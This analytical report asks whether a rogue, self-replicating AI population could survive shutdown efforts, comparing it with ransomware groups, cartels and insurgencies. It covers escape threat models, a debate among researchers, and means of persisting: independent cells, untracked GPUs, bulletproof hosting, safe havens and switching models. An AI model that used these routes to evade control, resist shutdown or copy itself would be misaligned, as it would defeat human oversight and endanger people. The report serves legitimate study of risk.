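# What criminal networks and insurgencies show about whether a rogue AI could persist

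## What is being compared, and who proposed the comparison?

A rogue AI population is a set of running AI agents that no person or organisation controls and that can start more copies of themselves. An AI agent is a program in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of actions, such as browsing the web, running code or paying a bill. AI risk researchers disagree about whether governments and companies could eliminate such a population once it was running on machines worldwide. Nobody has had to try yet, so some of them argue from human cases, since ransomware groups, drug cartels and insurgencies often keep operating for years while states try to destroy them. In this report, an "outlawed organisation" is any group that states are trying to destroy, and "persistence" means continuing to operate despite others' efforts to prevent it.

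Events in 2026 made the question less remote. ABC News' *Worries about an AI internet takeover gain new urgency among doomsday scenarios* (2026) described researchers' alarm at runaway bots that had reached the internet over the summer and, in at least one case, coordinated with one another. *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) sorts rogue activity into four types. AI systems have already done two of these, breaking into computers they had no permission to use and breaking out of environments meant to contain them. Sourbut's running example is the attack by a swarm of agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The other two, full escape and infiltration by an AI working as an insider, were still hypothetical when Sourbut wrote in October. A rogue AI population would require either a full escape or someone releasing one on purpose.

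### Three kinds of outlawed organisation

A ransomware group breaks into a victim's computers, encrypts the files and offers to sell the victim the key. Many groups also steal data and threaten to publish it. Larger groups divide the work between core developers and affiliates. The developers write the encrypting software and run the sites where victims negotiate and pay. The affiliates, who resemble franchisees more than employees, find the victims, break in and run the software. The two sides split the ransom. Affiliates can sign up with another supplier if theirs disappears, and the developers still have the software if an affiliate leaves.

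A drug cartel is mainly a trafficking business, although economists use the word "cartel" for sellers who fix prices. Its members make or buy drugs, move them across borders and sell them wholesale. No court will enforce their contracts, so they enforce them with violence. Their routes run through policed ports and towns, so they pay or threaten officials. Most traffickers want the state to ignore their business and have no wish to run the country themselves.

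Insurgents fight to overthrow a government, break away part of its territory or force it to change its policies. They avoid open battle with the army because they would lose. Instead, they rely on the people around them for food, recruits and information, and try to outlast the other side. The FARC guerrillas fought the Colombian state from 1964 until a peace agreement in 2016. An insurgency can end in a settlement because a government can grant what the insurgents want, an option that doesn't exist with a ransomware group.

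The three differ in how closely they resemble the AI case. Ransomware crews already work remotely, through rented servers and cryptocurrency, and most never meet their victims, while insurgents depend on terrain, food and loyalty. Applying lessons from ransomware to a rogue AI therefore requires fewer assumptions than applying lessons from insurgencies.

### Which AI agents count

A rogue population could consist of two kinds of agent, which fail in different ways. A self-hosted agent runs on its own copy of the weights, the file of numbers that makes up a trained model. A service-dependent agent sends requests to a company-run model and acts on the answers.

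A self-hosted agent is far larger than a service-dependent one. A model with 500 billion parameters, at two bytes each, fills a terabyte, and running it takes a set of GPUs, the specialised chips that supply most of the computing power ("compute") for AI. A service-dependent agent may differ from other agents using the same model only in a few text files that hold its instructions and memory. It can copy itself in seconds, but the company that runs the model can cut it off, and it then has to find another supplier or stop. Nobody can cut off a self-hosted agent this way, so its pursuers have to find the machine or the money that pays for it. One well-equipped machine could also run the model for copies on weaker machines, but anyone who seizes that machine disables all of them.

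A related case is agents that run unnoticed inside an AI company. METR (2026), which evaluates the capabilities and dangers of AI models, calls a set of agents running autonomously without human knowledge or permission a "rogue deployment". METR had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. It concluded in a June progress report that agents at these companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a minimal rogue deployment, but could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or made one robust against a high-priority effort to shut it down. A company pursuing agents on its own systems owns every machine they run on. Outlawed organisations become an interesting comparison when the agents are outside the company, because no single pursuer has that control there.

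Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, give the fullest definition of an agent that could survive outside human control. It works without human oversight, obtains and spends its own resources, moves or copies itself between infrastructures, and changes its methods when conditions change. They arrange these properties in levels. At Level 1, a human sponsor pays for the agent, and shutting it down is trivial. At Level 2, the agent covers its own costs but still runs on one host, so shutting down the host stops it however much money it has. At Level 3, it treats each host as disposable and survives through successive copies. At Level 4, it can also revise its own strategies and code. Their standard for persistence is fairly modest, requiring only that no single actor could practically shut the agent down. Several states and companies acting together might still manage it.

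### Elimination, suppression and growth

A campaign against a rogue AI population could end in elimination, meaning that no copy runs anywhere and none starts again. It could end in suppression, meaning that some copies still run but their pursuers keep the population's size, income or ability low. Or the campaign could fail, and the population could grow.

People who argue about whether an AI would be "unstoppable" often mix these up. Stored weights add to the confusion. If thousands of people have downloaded a model's weights, no government can delete every copy, but a file does nothing until someone or something runs it. The AI could therefore be restarted after every running copy had been shut down, but the stored files alone are not a surviving population.

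Qu and colleagues put their condition for persistence as a race: new copies must come online faster than defenders take old ones down. A little algebra shows what that leaves out. Let *n* be the number of running copies, *b* the rate at which an average copy starts new ones, and *d* the rate at which an average copy stops, because of a takedown or an unpaid bill. Then

*dn/dt = (b − d) × n*

With fixed rates, the population either grows exponentially or dies out, and rarely stays suppressed at a steady level. Suppression becomes possible when the rates depend on population size. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each copy starts 0.10 new copies a week, and that the weekly loss rate is 0.02 plus 0.0004 for every copy running, since a bigger population attracts more attention. Losses then balance gains at 200 copies, and the population returns to that level if it rises or falls. If the pursuers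 double the part of the loss rate that grows with size, the balance falls to 100 copies, but raising that part further never brings it to zero. To eliminate the population, they must raise the fixed part above 0.10, which means catching copies quickly even when hardly any are left and nobody is complaining about them.

So a population can persist without winning the race that Qu and colleagues describe, as long as new copies match losses at some population size. The calculation also assumes that losses are steady, but 100 copies that share a flaw could all be lost in an afternoon.

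### The 2024 exchange

The comparison with insurgents and hackers came up in 2024 in the comments under *We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation*, a post on LessWrong, a forum where people discuss AI risk. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie and Épiphanie Gédéon wrote the post at the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA in Paris. The post is about agents that can obtain their own resources, copy themselves and adapt to obstacles, an ability usually called ARA.

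Segerie and Gédéon argue that if a GPU costs a dollar an hour, an agent that can earn a dollar an hour, continuously and without help, can pay for itself and then for another copy. Something like exponential growth follows. They expected the number of copies to level off, but thought the plateau would be bad enough, because the agent would by then resemble an endemic virus. Its weights would already be on file-sharing networks. Restarting every machine at the big cloud companies would not be enough, because individuals could launch the model again or copies could lie dormant on private computers, and the agent would need to survive in only one place to spread again. Shutting down the internet would, over time, starve the cities that depend on it for logistics.

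Segerie and Gédéon then argued that selection would favour agents that resist removal, because those are the ones that remain. Over time the population should become better at resisting, and its goals should drift towards self-preservation and eventually towards takeover. Given an agent that can adapt fully, they put a 60% probability on an irreversible process and a gradual loss of control, though they presented the figure as a feeling. They conceded that early versions would probably be "very dumb", and that society could stop them if they caused enough trouble. They did not expect the first such agents to kill everyone, but the next generation frightened them. They wanted a nonproliferation treaty as the remedy.

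The AI researcher Richard Ngo answered that ARA was not a compelling threat. Rogue agents would live at the fringes of society and spend their effort fending off people trying to find them and shut them down. To stay relevant, they would also have to improve themselves as fast as the leading AI companies improved their models, with a small fraction of the compute. Once they spent large sums, they would have to fool the police as well. Ngo granted that a superintelligence could do all this. Among systems at about human level or slightly above, Ngo worried more about the millions that companies would deploy on purpose, some of them on very sensitive work.

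Another participant objected that rogue agents would have a vast supply of fairly skilled labour, which no human organisation has ever had. Ngo replied that more labour makes a group easier to detect, and guessed that it would be hard to stop such agents from committing crimes but relatively easy to stop them from paying for compute.

Hjalmar Wijk, a researcher at METR, defended the idea. Wijk wrote in a comment that agents with money would face three remaining problems: getting GPUs, setting them up and maintaining them, and evading whoever was looking for them. Wijk thought the first two could be solved because so many GPUs are untracked and sellers and cloud providers check customers' identities so loosely, and later added an estimate of the hardware a large model would need. For the third problem, Wijk imagined the population split into dozens or hundreds of separate cells, each with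 enough labour to work out its own security, so that the discovery of one would not expose the rest. Wijk also wrote that insurgent groups and hacker networks have historically seemed very hard to eliminate fully, even for opponents who spent heavily on the attempt.

The whole historical argument is that one sentence, which gives no cases or figures and is hedged with "seem". It does not mention cartels. They belong with the other two because they have survived a long and expensive campaign of the same kind, and because they show most clearly what bribery can buy.

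Wijk claimed only that rogue AIs of roughly human level, in a world like that of 2024, might be difficult to shut down fully even if the world made a concerted effort. Wijk did not claim that they could take 5% or more of the world's GPUs, or enough to compete with a well-funded company, and expected the world to shut them out of most of the GPU supply and their position to get worse with time. Wijk also did not claim that these skills alone would make a takeover possible or allow significant damage, and did not think the threat from self-replicating agents of modest intelligence deserved most of the field's attention.

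Ngo and Wijk disagree less than the tone of the thread suggests. Ngo predicted that rogue AIs would be suppressed, while Wijk doubted that they would be eliminated, and the 200 copies in the example above are consistent with both claims. Ngo's real disagreement is with the post, over whether a suppressed population stays suppressed. In the same thread, Gédéon named as a crux whether such an agent levels off or grows exponentially in its abilities and its appetite for takeover. Gédéon was unsure, but could imagine many scenarios in which it stagnated.

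Ngo answered with a different analogy: worrying about rogue agents while companies race to build stronger AI is like worrying about North Korea's weapons programme while the United States and China race to invent something worse than nuclear weapons. On this view, the rogue agents fall further behind every year, and a world with the will to halt the race could easily deal with them. The reply in defence of the post was that the agents need not do all the improving themselves, because people who publish open models and make them cheaper to run would do much of it for them. That reply has some force, because a population of agents that adopts each new open model falls no further behind than open models do, and it becomes more capable in absolute terms even while it loses ground to the leading companies. The reply gives much less reason to think the population would catch up.

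### What the comparison can show

If a ransomware crew can turn stolen cryptocurrency into spendable money while police in several countries are looking for them, then pursuit alone does not make this impossible. But an AI might still be unable to do it, because the crew may have relied on things that software lacks, such as a passport, a relative who works at a bank, or a government that tolerates crimes against foreigners. For each case, we therefore also need to ask what the group relied on to succeed.

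The famous cases are also a biased sample. People remember the guerrillas who lasted fifty years and forget the ones the police arrested within months, so the survivors are poor evidence of how likely a group is to last. The comparison can also understate a rogue AI's chances, because human groups fail through informers, quarrels and old age, which may be much less of a problem for a set of identical programs. But the programs need electricity and expensive chips whenever they run, while a guerrilla can go home and farm for a year.

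Accounts of how outlawed organisations survive keep returning to four ingredients, and each has to pass the same test of whether software could supply it:

- Safe havens are places or jurisdictions where the pursuing state cannot or will not act, or where the host does not cooperate with it. A rogue AI would need one for its machines, and it is unclear what it could offer a host in return.
- Income pays for everything else, and criminals usually have to launder it, which means turning the proceeds of crime into money they can spend without revealing where it came from. For an AI the largest bill would probably be compute.
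- Corruption is protection, information or inaction that a group gets from officials or insiders by payment or threat. It has always passed between people, and an AI would have to manage it through a screen.
- Redundancy means having enough spare people, copies, routes or sites that losing some of them does not stop the whole. Here software looks strongest, since copying is what it does best, but a thousand identical copies also share every weakness, and one discovery could disable them all. Engineers call that a common-cause failure, and Wijk's separate cells, each working out its own security, were an attempt to avoid it.

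## How often do outlawed organisations survive, and what ends them?

The best survival statistics cover terrorist groups and insurgencies, because researchers have kept lists of both for decades. Figures on criminal groups are newer and rougher, and most come from security companies that track ransomware. Many groups in both sets of figures did not last long, but their end often changed less than their pursuers had hoped, because members carried on elsewhere.

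### How terrorist groups and insurgencies end

Jones and Libicki (2008), in *How Terrorist Groups End*, traced 648 groups that operated at some time between 1968 and 2006. They counted any non-state organisation that used political violence against civilians, so their list runs from tiny cells to armies of more than 10,000. Nearly two-thirds had fewer than 100 members. They dated each group's end from the first evidence that it had disappeared or given up terrorism, and chose the one cause they thought mattered most. Of the 648 groups, 404 had ended by 2006 and 244 were still active.

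| How the group ended | Groups | Share of the 268 endings without splintering | Share of all 404 endings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 114 | 43% | 28% |
| Policing | 107 | 40% | 26% |
| Victory | 27 | 10% | 7% |
| Military force | 20 | 7% | 5% |
| Splintering | 136 | – | 34% |

"Politics" covers groups that reached a peace agreement, as the M-19 guerrillas did with the Colombian government in 1989, and groups that gave up violence without one. One French left-wing group briefly turned to terrorism over the war in Afghanistan in 2001 and then went back to peaceful protest. "Policing" means that police or intelligence agencies arrested or killed key members.

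The shares that people usually quote from the book are those in the third column. They leave out splintering, where members joined or founded other groups and went on using terrorism. Jones and Libicki had a good reason to leave it out, since they wanted to know how terrorism stops, but splintering was the commonest way for a group to end. (The book puts its share at 28%, but 136 out of 404 is 34%.)

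Groups with narrow demands were the most likely to end through politics. Religious groups, which often wanted things no government could grant, were harder to eliminate. Only 32% of them had ended by 2006, compared with 62% of all groups, and their later founding dates did not explain the gap. None of the 45 religious groups that ended had won. Splintering ended 26 of them, policing 13, military force three and a turn to politics three. Whether anyone could bargain with a rogue AI population would depend on what its agents wanted, and on whether the rest would keep a promise that some of them made.

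Size mattered more than anything else Jones and Libicki measured. Policing worked well against groups with fewer than 1,000 members and almost never against bigger ones, while groups with more than 10,000 won over a quarter of the time. A group's peak size accounted for 32% of the variation in outcomes, and adding ideology, national income, political freedom and the group's goals raised that only to 34%. Larger groups also tended to last longer, though perhaps only because groups that last have more time to recruit.

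The groups that grew big enough to fight an insurgency were much harder to stop. Of those that ended, nearly half reached a settlement and a quarter won. Armies defeated 19% according to the book's summary and 25% according to its second chapter.

*How Insurgencies End* (Connable and Libicki, 2010) covers 89 whole insurgencies, some of which involved several groups. RAND analysts judged their outcomes using data collected in 2006. The government had won 28 and the insurgents 26. Another 19 had mixed outcomes, such as a negotiated settlement, and 16 were still going on. The median length was ten years. Of the 73 that had ended, 62 lasted at least two years, 37 at least ten and 12 at least twenty. An insurgency could survive for decades and still fail, and the government's chances improved slightly the longer the fighting went on, contrary to the common saying that insurgents win by not losing.

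Those endings are hard to date. The government tends to collapse quickly when insurgents win, but when they lose, the violence usually fades over years, and a movement that seems finished may only be dormant. Peru defeated the Shining Path guerrillas in 1992, and they re-emerged about ten years later.

A third RAND project gives similar lengths. *Paths to Victory* (Paul, Clarke and colleagues, 2013) covers 71 insurgencies that began and ended between 1944 and 2010. It focuses mainly on what governments did right or wrong, and records nearly 300 factors for each case. A separate volume has detailed histories of 41 of the 71. Going by first and last years, these 41 lasted a median of twelve years, ranging from Bangladesh, which began and ended in 1971, to Guatemala, which lasted 36 years.

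A list of finished wars leaves out those still being fought, which tend to be long. By 2010, the FARC had been at war in Colombia for 46 years, and the war lasted another six. The army had badly weakened the guerrillas and killed several of their leaders before formal peace talks opened in Havana in 2012. Under the 2016 agreement, the FARC disarmed in exchange for a legal party with guaranteed seats in Congress, lighter sentences for members who admitted their crimes, and promises of rural reform. Some units refused and went on fighting and trafficking cocaine. In the table above, the FARC would fairly count as ending through politics, because the settlement ended the organisation. But the military campaign had made a settlement more attractive to its leaders, and the units that refused were a case of splintering.

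### Do most groups die in their first year?

In a 1992 encyclopaedia article, the political scientist David Rapoport wrote that "perhaps as many as 90 percent" of modern terrorist groups last less than a year. Nobody had yet compiled a worldwide data set that could test this, but dozens of later books and articles repeated the number. In *Do 90 percent of terrorist groups last less than a year?*, Phillips (2017) compared it with eight data sets. The share of groups that did not outlast their first year averaged 52%, and ranged from 25% in Jones and Libicki's data to 74% in a list compiled by the criminologist Laura Dugan. Rapoport had narrowed his claim to left-wing groups in 2004. Those groups failed more often than religious or ethnic ones, but their rate was also far below 90%.

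Much of the variation in failure rates comes from what each researcher counted as a group. The three lists with the highest failure rates each hold more than 2,000 names, while the three with the lowest hold about 600. Short lists probably miss small groups that ended quickly, while long ones may count an alias or a cell as a separate group, which then appears to have ended when its name falls out of use. If Phillips leaves out the three short lists, the average failure rate rises to 68%.

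Rapoport also wrote that nearly half of the groups that survive their first year are gone by their tenth, and the data fit this claim better. The share gone by then was 62% in Jones and Libicki's data, 78% in Dugan's, and 35% in a list by the economists Khusrav Gaibulloev and Todd Sandler. Combined with the first-year figures, these give a new group roughly a 6% chance of reaching its tenth year on Dugan's numbers, 28% on Jones and Libicki's, and 48% on Gaibulloev and Sandler's. These estimates are crude because some of the groups were founded too recently to have reached ten years.

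Phillips notes that case studies concentrate on groups that lasted for decades, which adds to the bias towards famous survivors. The insurgency data have the same bias, since they list a movement only once it has grown into a war. Connable and Libicki cite an estimate that every Latin American insurrection modelled on Cuba's failed, so completely that not even the names survived. A better starting estimate is therefore that a new group has about a one in two chance of ending within a year, with the evidence ranging from one in four to three in four. Even that may overstate a new group's chance of surviving, because a group that the police break up before its first attack may never enter a database. On the other hand, some of the groups that ended early had just lost interest, and a rogue AI might not.

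### When the brand dies and the business grows

New ransomware groups now seem to stop operating even sooner. *Threat Actors Surge*, by the cyber-risk monitoring company Black Kite, puts the median lifespan of groups first seen between April and September 2025 at 4.9 months. The median was 12.8 months for groups first seen in the same months of 2024 and followed for the same length of time.

The number of groups has nevertheless risen. According to Help Net Security's *Ransomware in 2026* (2026), Black Kite counted 61 new groups between April 2025 and March 2026, and 146 active groups by June 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *A New Ransomware Threat Actor Emerges Every Week, Warns Report* (2026) puts the number a year earlier at 105. If 61 groups joined those 105 and 146 remained, only about 20 had disappeared, far fewer than a median life of five months would suggest. However, the two counts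 cover slightly different months, and some of the 146 groups were probably dormant. Other companies count fewer groups; Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware* (2025) reported a record 85 in the third quarter of 2025.

All these companies are really counting names. *Ransom Who?* (2026) describes a week in August 2026 when one public tracker listed 40 active groups, eight of them new to its weekly view. A new name might belong to a new group, an old group under another name, or an experienced affiliate who had gone independent. So some of the "deaths" behind the 4.9-month figure are name changes, and the people involved may have had much longer careers.

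Darknet markets are hidden websites where sellers of drugs and stolen data meet buyers. Silk Road, the first large one, ran from 2011 to 2013, AlphaBay from 2014 to 2017, and Hydra from 2015 to 2022. Police closed all three. These were among the biggest markets, so they are a poor guide to how long an ordinary one lasts. As with ransomware, the trade continued after each closure.

Ransomware attackers can stay in business after the group that supplies them shuts down. RansomHub appeared in early 2024, and Rapid7's *Q2 2025 Ransomware Trends Analysis* ranks it as the most prolific group of that year. It still ranked first in the first quarter of 2025. At the beginning of April, after about fourteen months, its servers went offline and it stopped operating completely. Most of its affiliates moved to other suppliers, such as DragonForce and LockBit.

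The ransomware business survived the loss of RansomHub, its leading group in 2024. Check Point Research found that groups posted an average of 535 victims a month in the third quarter of 2025, up 27% from about 420 a year earlier. That was below the peak in early 2025, when RansomHub was still running, so its loss may have hurt the business somewhat. Over the whole of 2025, the security company Searchlight Cyber counted 7,458 listed victims, 30% more than in 2024, as Digitalisation World's *Ransomware surge* reports. It also counted 124 active groups, 73 of them new. The victim lists come from the criminals, who have reasons to exaggerate, and don't show how much anyone paid.

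Some ransomware criminals have worked for several groups in succession. Check Point Research's *The State of Ransomware Q1 2026* (2026) identifies the operator of the Devman group as a former affiliate of the earlier groups Conti and Black Basta. Devman's sites were offline by early February 2026. Cisco Talos' *Ransomware in 2025* suggests that Akira and Play, two of the year's most active groups, did well partly because they took in affiliates from defunct groups such as LockBit. LockBit returned with new software in September 2025.

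The evidence that ransomware as a whole survives is much stronger than the evidence that any one group does. Security Point Break (2026) reports the security company GuidePoint's view that takedowns and arrests disrupt single brands but have not slowed ransomware overall. One group, The Gentlemen, went from 35 victims to 182 in a single quarter while others were fading. A ransomware brand is easy to replace because the affiliates have the skills and demand for their work remains. The same was true of the cocaine trade after the Medellín and Cali cartels fell apart in the 1990s.

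### Which of these would an AI population resemble?

A single running copy of an AI is most like one member of a group, or a small cell. Losing it early matters little if it has already started a replacement. Suppose copies had the same median life as new ransomware brands, 4.9 months, and a constant risk of loss. Their average life would then be about seven months (4.9 divided by the natural logarithm of 2), and the population would hold steady if each copy started one new copy every seven months on average. That sounds easy for software. Paying for the hardware and keeping the replacements from being caught together would be harder.

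A set of AI copies that share the same weights is closer to a brand such as RansomHub, whose affiliates all depended on one supplier's software and servers. The copies likewise depend on one set of weights and share any weaknesses in them. RansomHub's affiliates escaped its collapse by switching suppliers. An AI agent could try something similar by passing its money, instructions and notes to a different model. The population of rogue agents could then continue even if the original copies disappeared.

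A ransomware affiliate who moves from RansomHub to DragonForce keeps the same skills and the same wish to get rich. An AI agent that changes models may not keep its skills or goals, because much of what it can do and tends to want is in its weights. Its notes would survive the change, but the new model might either carry on from them or decline.

The rogue AI population as a whole looks most like the ransomware business, which keeps attracting people who were never part of the groups that shut down. If police arrested every affiliate working today, others would see the same profits and start again. But if someone eliminated every running rogue AI, new ones would appear only if more models escaped or people released them. The record of ransomware is good evidence that rogue AIs could keep appearing under those conditions, but weaker evidence that any particular population would last.

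That difference matters for Segerie and Gédéon's argument that selection would make rogue agents harder to remove. Selection only works if survivors pass something on, such as weights, methods or money. Unrelated escapes that were each shut down within months would leave later agents very little to inherit.

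## What does a safe haven provide, and who might shelter a rogue AI?

A new group is easiest to destroy while it is small, and a safe haven can help it survive that stage. On 24 December 1989, Charles Taylor started a rebellion in Liberia with a few dozen men armed with rifles and pistols. The government had thousands of troops, but Taylor's men had set out from neighbouring Côte d'Ivoire and could slip back across the border when the army came. They lasted long enough for Liberians who hated the government to join them, and within a year the president was dead. *Rebels Without Borders* (Salehyan, 2006) uses the case to argue that a state has far more force than any rebel group inside its own territory, but its soldiers and police normally can't follow rebels across the border.

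### What a haven does for insurgents

A safe haven protects a group from arrest, but to do more than hide, the group also needs time to reorganise after a defeat, somewhere to store weapons and money, people to recruit, and contact with suppliers. How much of this a haven offers depends largely on the host. A sponsor wants the group to succeed and gives it money, weapons or training. A tolerant host gives little but leaves the group alone, usually on conditions. In remote mountains or a collapsed state, there may be no host, and the group is safe because no government's police can reach it.

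Armed groups often receive foreign help. *Large-N Analysis in the Study of Conflict* (2019) cites a data set in which almost 60% of the 454 armed groups that fought governments after 1945 received military, material or logistical support from another state. Salehyan found that 55% of rebel groups had used territory outside the state they were fighting.

Salehyan tested whether foreign bases prolong wars, using conflict histories and news archives to grade rebels' use of foreign territory as none, limited or extensive. A statistical model estimated that a war in its first year had a 77% chance of continuing for another year without foreign bases, 89% with limited ones and 95% with extensive ones. If these chances stayed the same every year, 7% of wars without foreign bases would still be going after ten years, compared with 31% with limited bases and 60% with extensive ones.

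Some of this pattern may arise because groups strong enough to last have more time to build camps abroad and are more attractive to foreign backers. Another of Salehyan's tests is less open to that objection, because ethnic groups rarely choose where they live. In data on ethnic groups from 1980 to 2000, 42% of observations of groups concentrated near an international border included some rebellion, compared with 17% of other observations. The difference remained after Salehyan controlled for economic discrimination, democracy and ethnic kin abroad.

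Salehyan expected rebels to find shelter in states that were rivals of their enemy or too weak to keep them out, and the results suggest that the two kinds of haven work differently. A civil war next door, used as a sign of a weak neighbour, doubled the estimated yearly risk of a new conflict from 1.5% to 3%, but did little to prolong one. Refugee communities in a rival state did prolong wars. Salehyan's tentative explanation is that a weak host often tolerates raids by the pursuing army, while a rival is more likely to treat them as an attack. So a haven seems to last longest when a functioning state backs it.

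James Fearon and David Laitin made the best-known argument about unreachable territory in *Ethnicity, Insurgency, and Civil War* (2003). They saw insurgency as a technique that small bands can use wherever the police and army are weak, and that rough terrain makes easier. They estimated that a country about half covered by mountains had a 13% chance of a civil war starting within a decade, against 6.5% for a similar country with no mountains. Poverty, which they took as a sign of a weak state, mattered more. But their results are about how wars start, and are little help in judging how long wars last.

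Paul Staniland argued in *Defeating Transnational Insurgencies* (2005) that a government facing rebels with a foreign haven should concentrate on closing its own border instead of attacking or coercing the host country. France had tried this in Algeria. From 1957, an electrified fence along the Tunisian border, backed by troops, stopped most of the fighters who tried to cross. This made the haven much less useful, but the rebel army there survived, with thousands of trained men remaining in Tunisia for the rest of the war, and Algeria still became independent in 1962.

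### The Taliban in Pakistan

The Afghan Taliban got all five benefits from Pakistan. American and allied Afghan forces drove them from power in late 2001, and many of the surviving leaders crossed into Pakistan. There they set up a leadership council around the city of Quetta and had several years to rebuild before the insurgency became serious in about 2006. They recruited in religious schools and among the millions of Afghan refugees in Pakistan. Wounded fighters went to Pakistani hospitals, and their families lived in Pakistani towns. Weapons and money were safe there. American officials traced much of the fertiliser in the Taliban's bombs to Pakistani factories.

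Pakistan's attitude varied from place to place. For years, its army had little control over parts of the mountainous tribal areas, where the United States killed many militants with drones. In Quetta, a garrison city, the state could have acted against them but mostly chose not to. Most outside accounts say that Pakistan's military intelligence service also gave the Taliban money, training and advice, which Pakistan denied. The usual explanation is that Pakistan feared a government in Kabul friendly to India.

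The United States had about 100,000 troops in Afghanistan at the peak, but it supplied many of them through the port of Karachi, and Pakistan had nuclear weapons. American drones hardly ever struck Balochistan, Quetta's province, though one strike there killed the Taliban's leader, Akhtar Mansour, in May 2016. Al-Qaeda hid in the same country and some of the same mountains, but Pakistan helped the Americans hunt it, and it lost many of its senior leaders there. Pakistan's attitude toward each group probably explains much of the difference.

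In return, the Taliban became dependent on Pakistan. In February 2010 Pakistani agents arrested their deputy leader, Abdul Ghani Baradar, in Karachi. Baradar had been in contact with the Afghan government, and Afghan officials said that Pakistan wanted to stop peace talks it didn't control. Pakistan released him in October 2018, when the United States wanted him for its own talks with the Taliban. In February 2020 he signed the agreement under which American troops left.

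The haven was only one reason the Taliban won the war. They also had support in the Afghan countryside and faced a government weakened by corruption. But it is hard to see how the leaders of 2002 could have rebuilt the movement in Afghanistan while American forces were looking for them.

The policy also harmed Pakistan. A separate movement, the Pakistani Taliban, turned on the Pakistani state, and in October 2025 Pakistan's army was fighting the Afghan government that it had once sheltered. Salehyan's *Transnational Insurgencies and the Escalation of Regional Conflict* points out that rebel sanctuaries can start conflicts between neighbouring states, and Pakistan is an extreme case of this common problem.

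### Russia's conditional tolerance of ransomware

Ransomware crews can live at home and attack people abroad, so they don't need camps across a border. The Record notes that Russia's constitution forbids the extradition of Russian citizens, and that the FSB, the domestic security service, has no formal power to investigate crimes committed in other countries. A Russian who attacks only foreigners is therefore fairly safe unless Russian officials decide otherwise.

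Russia offers cybercriminals more than protection. Lusthaus's *The Cybercrime Industry*, based on interviews with almost 250 police officers, security professionals and former criminals, finds that cybercrime clusters in particular places. The former Soviet countries train many excellent programmers but offer them few well-paid legal jobs, so criminal businesses there have plenty of people to recruit. Many groups also work face to face, some in ordinary offices, because strangers online are hard to trust. They can find suppliers on internet forums that rate sellers, settle disputes and hold payments until the goods arrive. These forums don't need a safe country the way their users do, but after police infiltrated several of them in the 2000s, many experienced criminals withdrew into small closed circles.

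Russia and Ukraine both have this pool of talent, and *Lawless cyberspace* (Rodeheffer, 2025) counts both among the hosts of the world's most sophisticated cybercrime. Their governments now treat cybercrime very differently. In November 2026, Ukrainian police working with the FBI searched 66 places and arrested four suspected leaders of a ransomware network. *Ukraine exposes ransomware network extorting US oil, healthcare firms* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the wider network had more than 60 people in eight jurisdictions, including former members of Conti, once among the biggest ransomware groups.

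*Dark Covenant 3.0*, a study by the security company Recorded Future, gives the fullest account of the Russian arrangement, covering May 2024 to September 2025. The basic rule is not to attack Russia or its partners in the Commonwealth of Independent States, a group of former Soviet countries. During that period, ransomware operators also told affiliates not to attack the BRICS countries, which include China, India and Brazil. Not everyone obeyed, since ransomware sites listed 100 Indian victims in 2024, more than for any other Asian country.

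The security services may also ask for favours. In leaked chats, a Conti member wrote that contacts in Russia's foreign intelligence service wanted information related to COVID-19, and the group reportedly targeted the investigative website Bellingcat for the FSB. Britain's National Crime Agency, quoted by The Insider, found that Russian intelligence had tasked the hacking group Evil Corp with attacks and espionage before 2019. Some criminals also pay for protection. A researcher told New Lines Magazine, in *The Story Behind a Russian Hacker's Arrest in the US*, that hackers also benefit the state by bringing in revenue and disrupting Western economies.

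Pressure on the arrangement grew in May 2024, when European and American police began Operation Endgame, a series of seizures and public accusations aimed at the suppliers of ransomware groups. That September they seized the servers of Cryptex and two other laundering services. About a week later, Russia's Investigative Committee announced nearly 100 arrests connected with Cryptex and one of the other two services. Recorded Future thinks investigators must have been preparing a case of that size for some time. German police had also named several senior members of Conti and the related group Trickbot, including Vitalii Kovalev, whom they call Conti's leader. By September 2025 Recorded Future had seen no Russian action against Kovalev, and the detentions of other members had mostly been short or unclear.

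Recorded Future concludes that Russia now manages its cybercriminals, protecting those who are useful to the intelligence services and giving up those who only move money. The pattern of arrests fits that conclusion, but it could also arise without any central policy if different agencies had ties to different criminals. The Investigative Committee led the Cryptex case, and some Conti members believed that the police were against them while the intelligence services were neutral or sympathetic.

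Arrests of money movers have continued. In August 2026 the FSB itself arrested more than 20 people at illegal cryptocurrency exchanges in Moscow's financial district (The Moscow Times, *FSB Raids Moscow City Crypto Exchanges Accused of Laundering Stolen Cash*, 2026).

A state that shelters criminals can later turn on them. One forum user thought that the Russian developers of a data-stealing program were safe even if they had to share their income with officials. Another replied that eventually the "money will run out and your own will eat you to the bone". When Russian police arrested a member of the ransomware group REvil in November 2023, members of another group, Black Basta, wiped the wallets they had shared with him. Impostors can also exploit criminals' fear of the authorities. *Moscow Man Charged in Extortion of Conti Ransomware Gang* (Apostol, 2026) reports that Russian authorities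 charged a man in February 2026 with posing as an FSB officer and demanding money from Conti for protection.

Leaving Russia is also a risk. The United States extradited three Russians in separate cybercrime cases between June and September 2026, according to The Moscow Times' *U.S. Extradites 3 Russians Accused of Cybercrime Since June* (2026). Eckel notes in *An Alleged Russian FSB Hacker Traveled To Thailand* that arrests abroad are still relatively rare, and Russia has recovered some convicted cybercriminals through prisoner exchanges, two in August 2024 and a third in February 2025.

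### Bulletproof hosting

A hacker can be safe at home while police seize the servers he rents. Criminals therefore use "bulletproof" hosts, companies that rent out servers and ignore complaints about how customers use them. Because these hosts shelter machines, they are the closest existing thing to the haven a rogue AI would need.

Sanctions on these companies have achieved little so far. The European Union sanctioned the owners of one, Stark Industries, in May 2025. Krebs on Security reported that by September, Stark had changed its name and transferred its assets to other companies under the same control. Recorded Future found that Stark had probably moved some equipment to a Moscow host before the sanctions, after reading in the press that they were coming. The United States sanctioned another Russian host, Aeza, in July 2025, and Aeza began moving parts of its network to companies in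 Serbia and Britain.

Arrests hurt Aeza more. In April 2025, Russian police detained its chief executive and a co-founder, apparently because the company hosted a market that sold drugs inside Russia. Customers complained of failing servers and frozen payments, and a criminal forum banned the company for scamming. Rival hosts quickly offered to take in its customers. The arrests damaged one company but did little to reduce the supply of such hosting, just as the failure of one ransomware brand does little to reduce the supply of ransomware.

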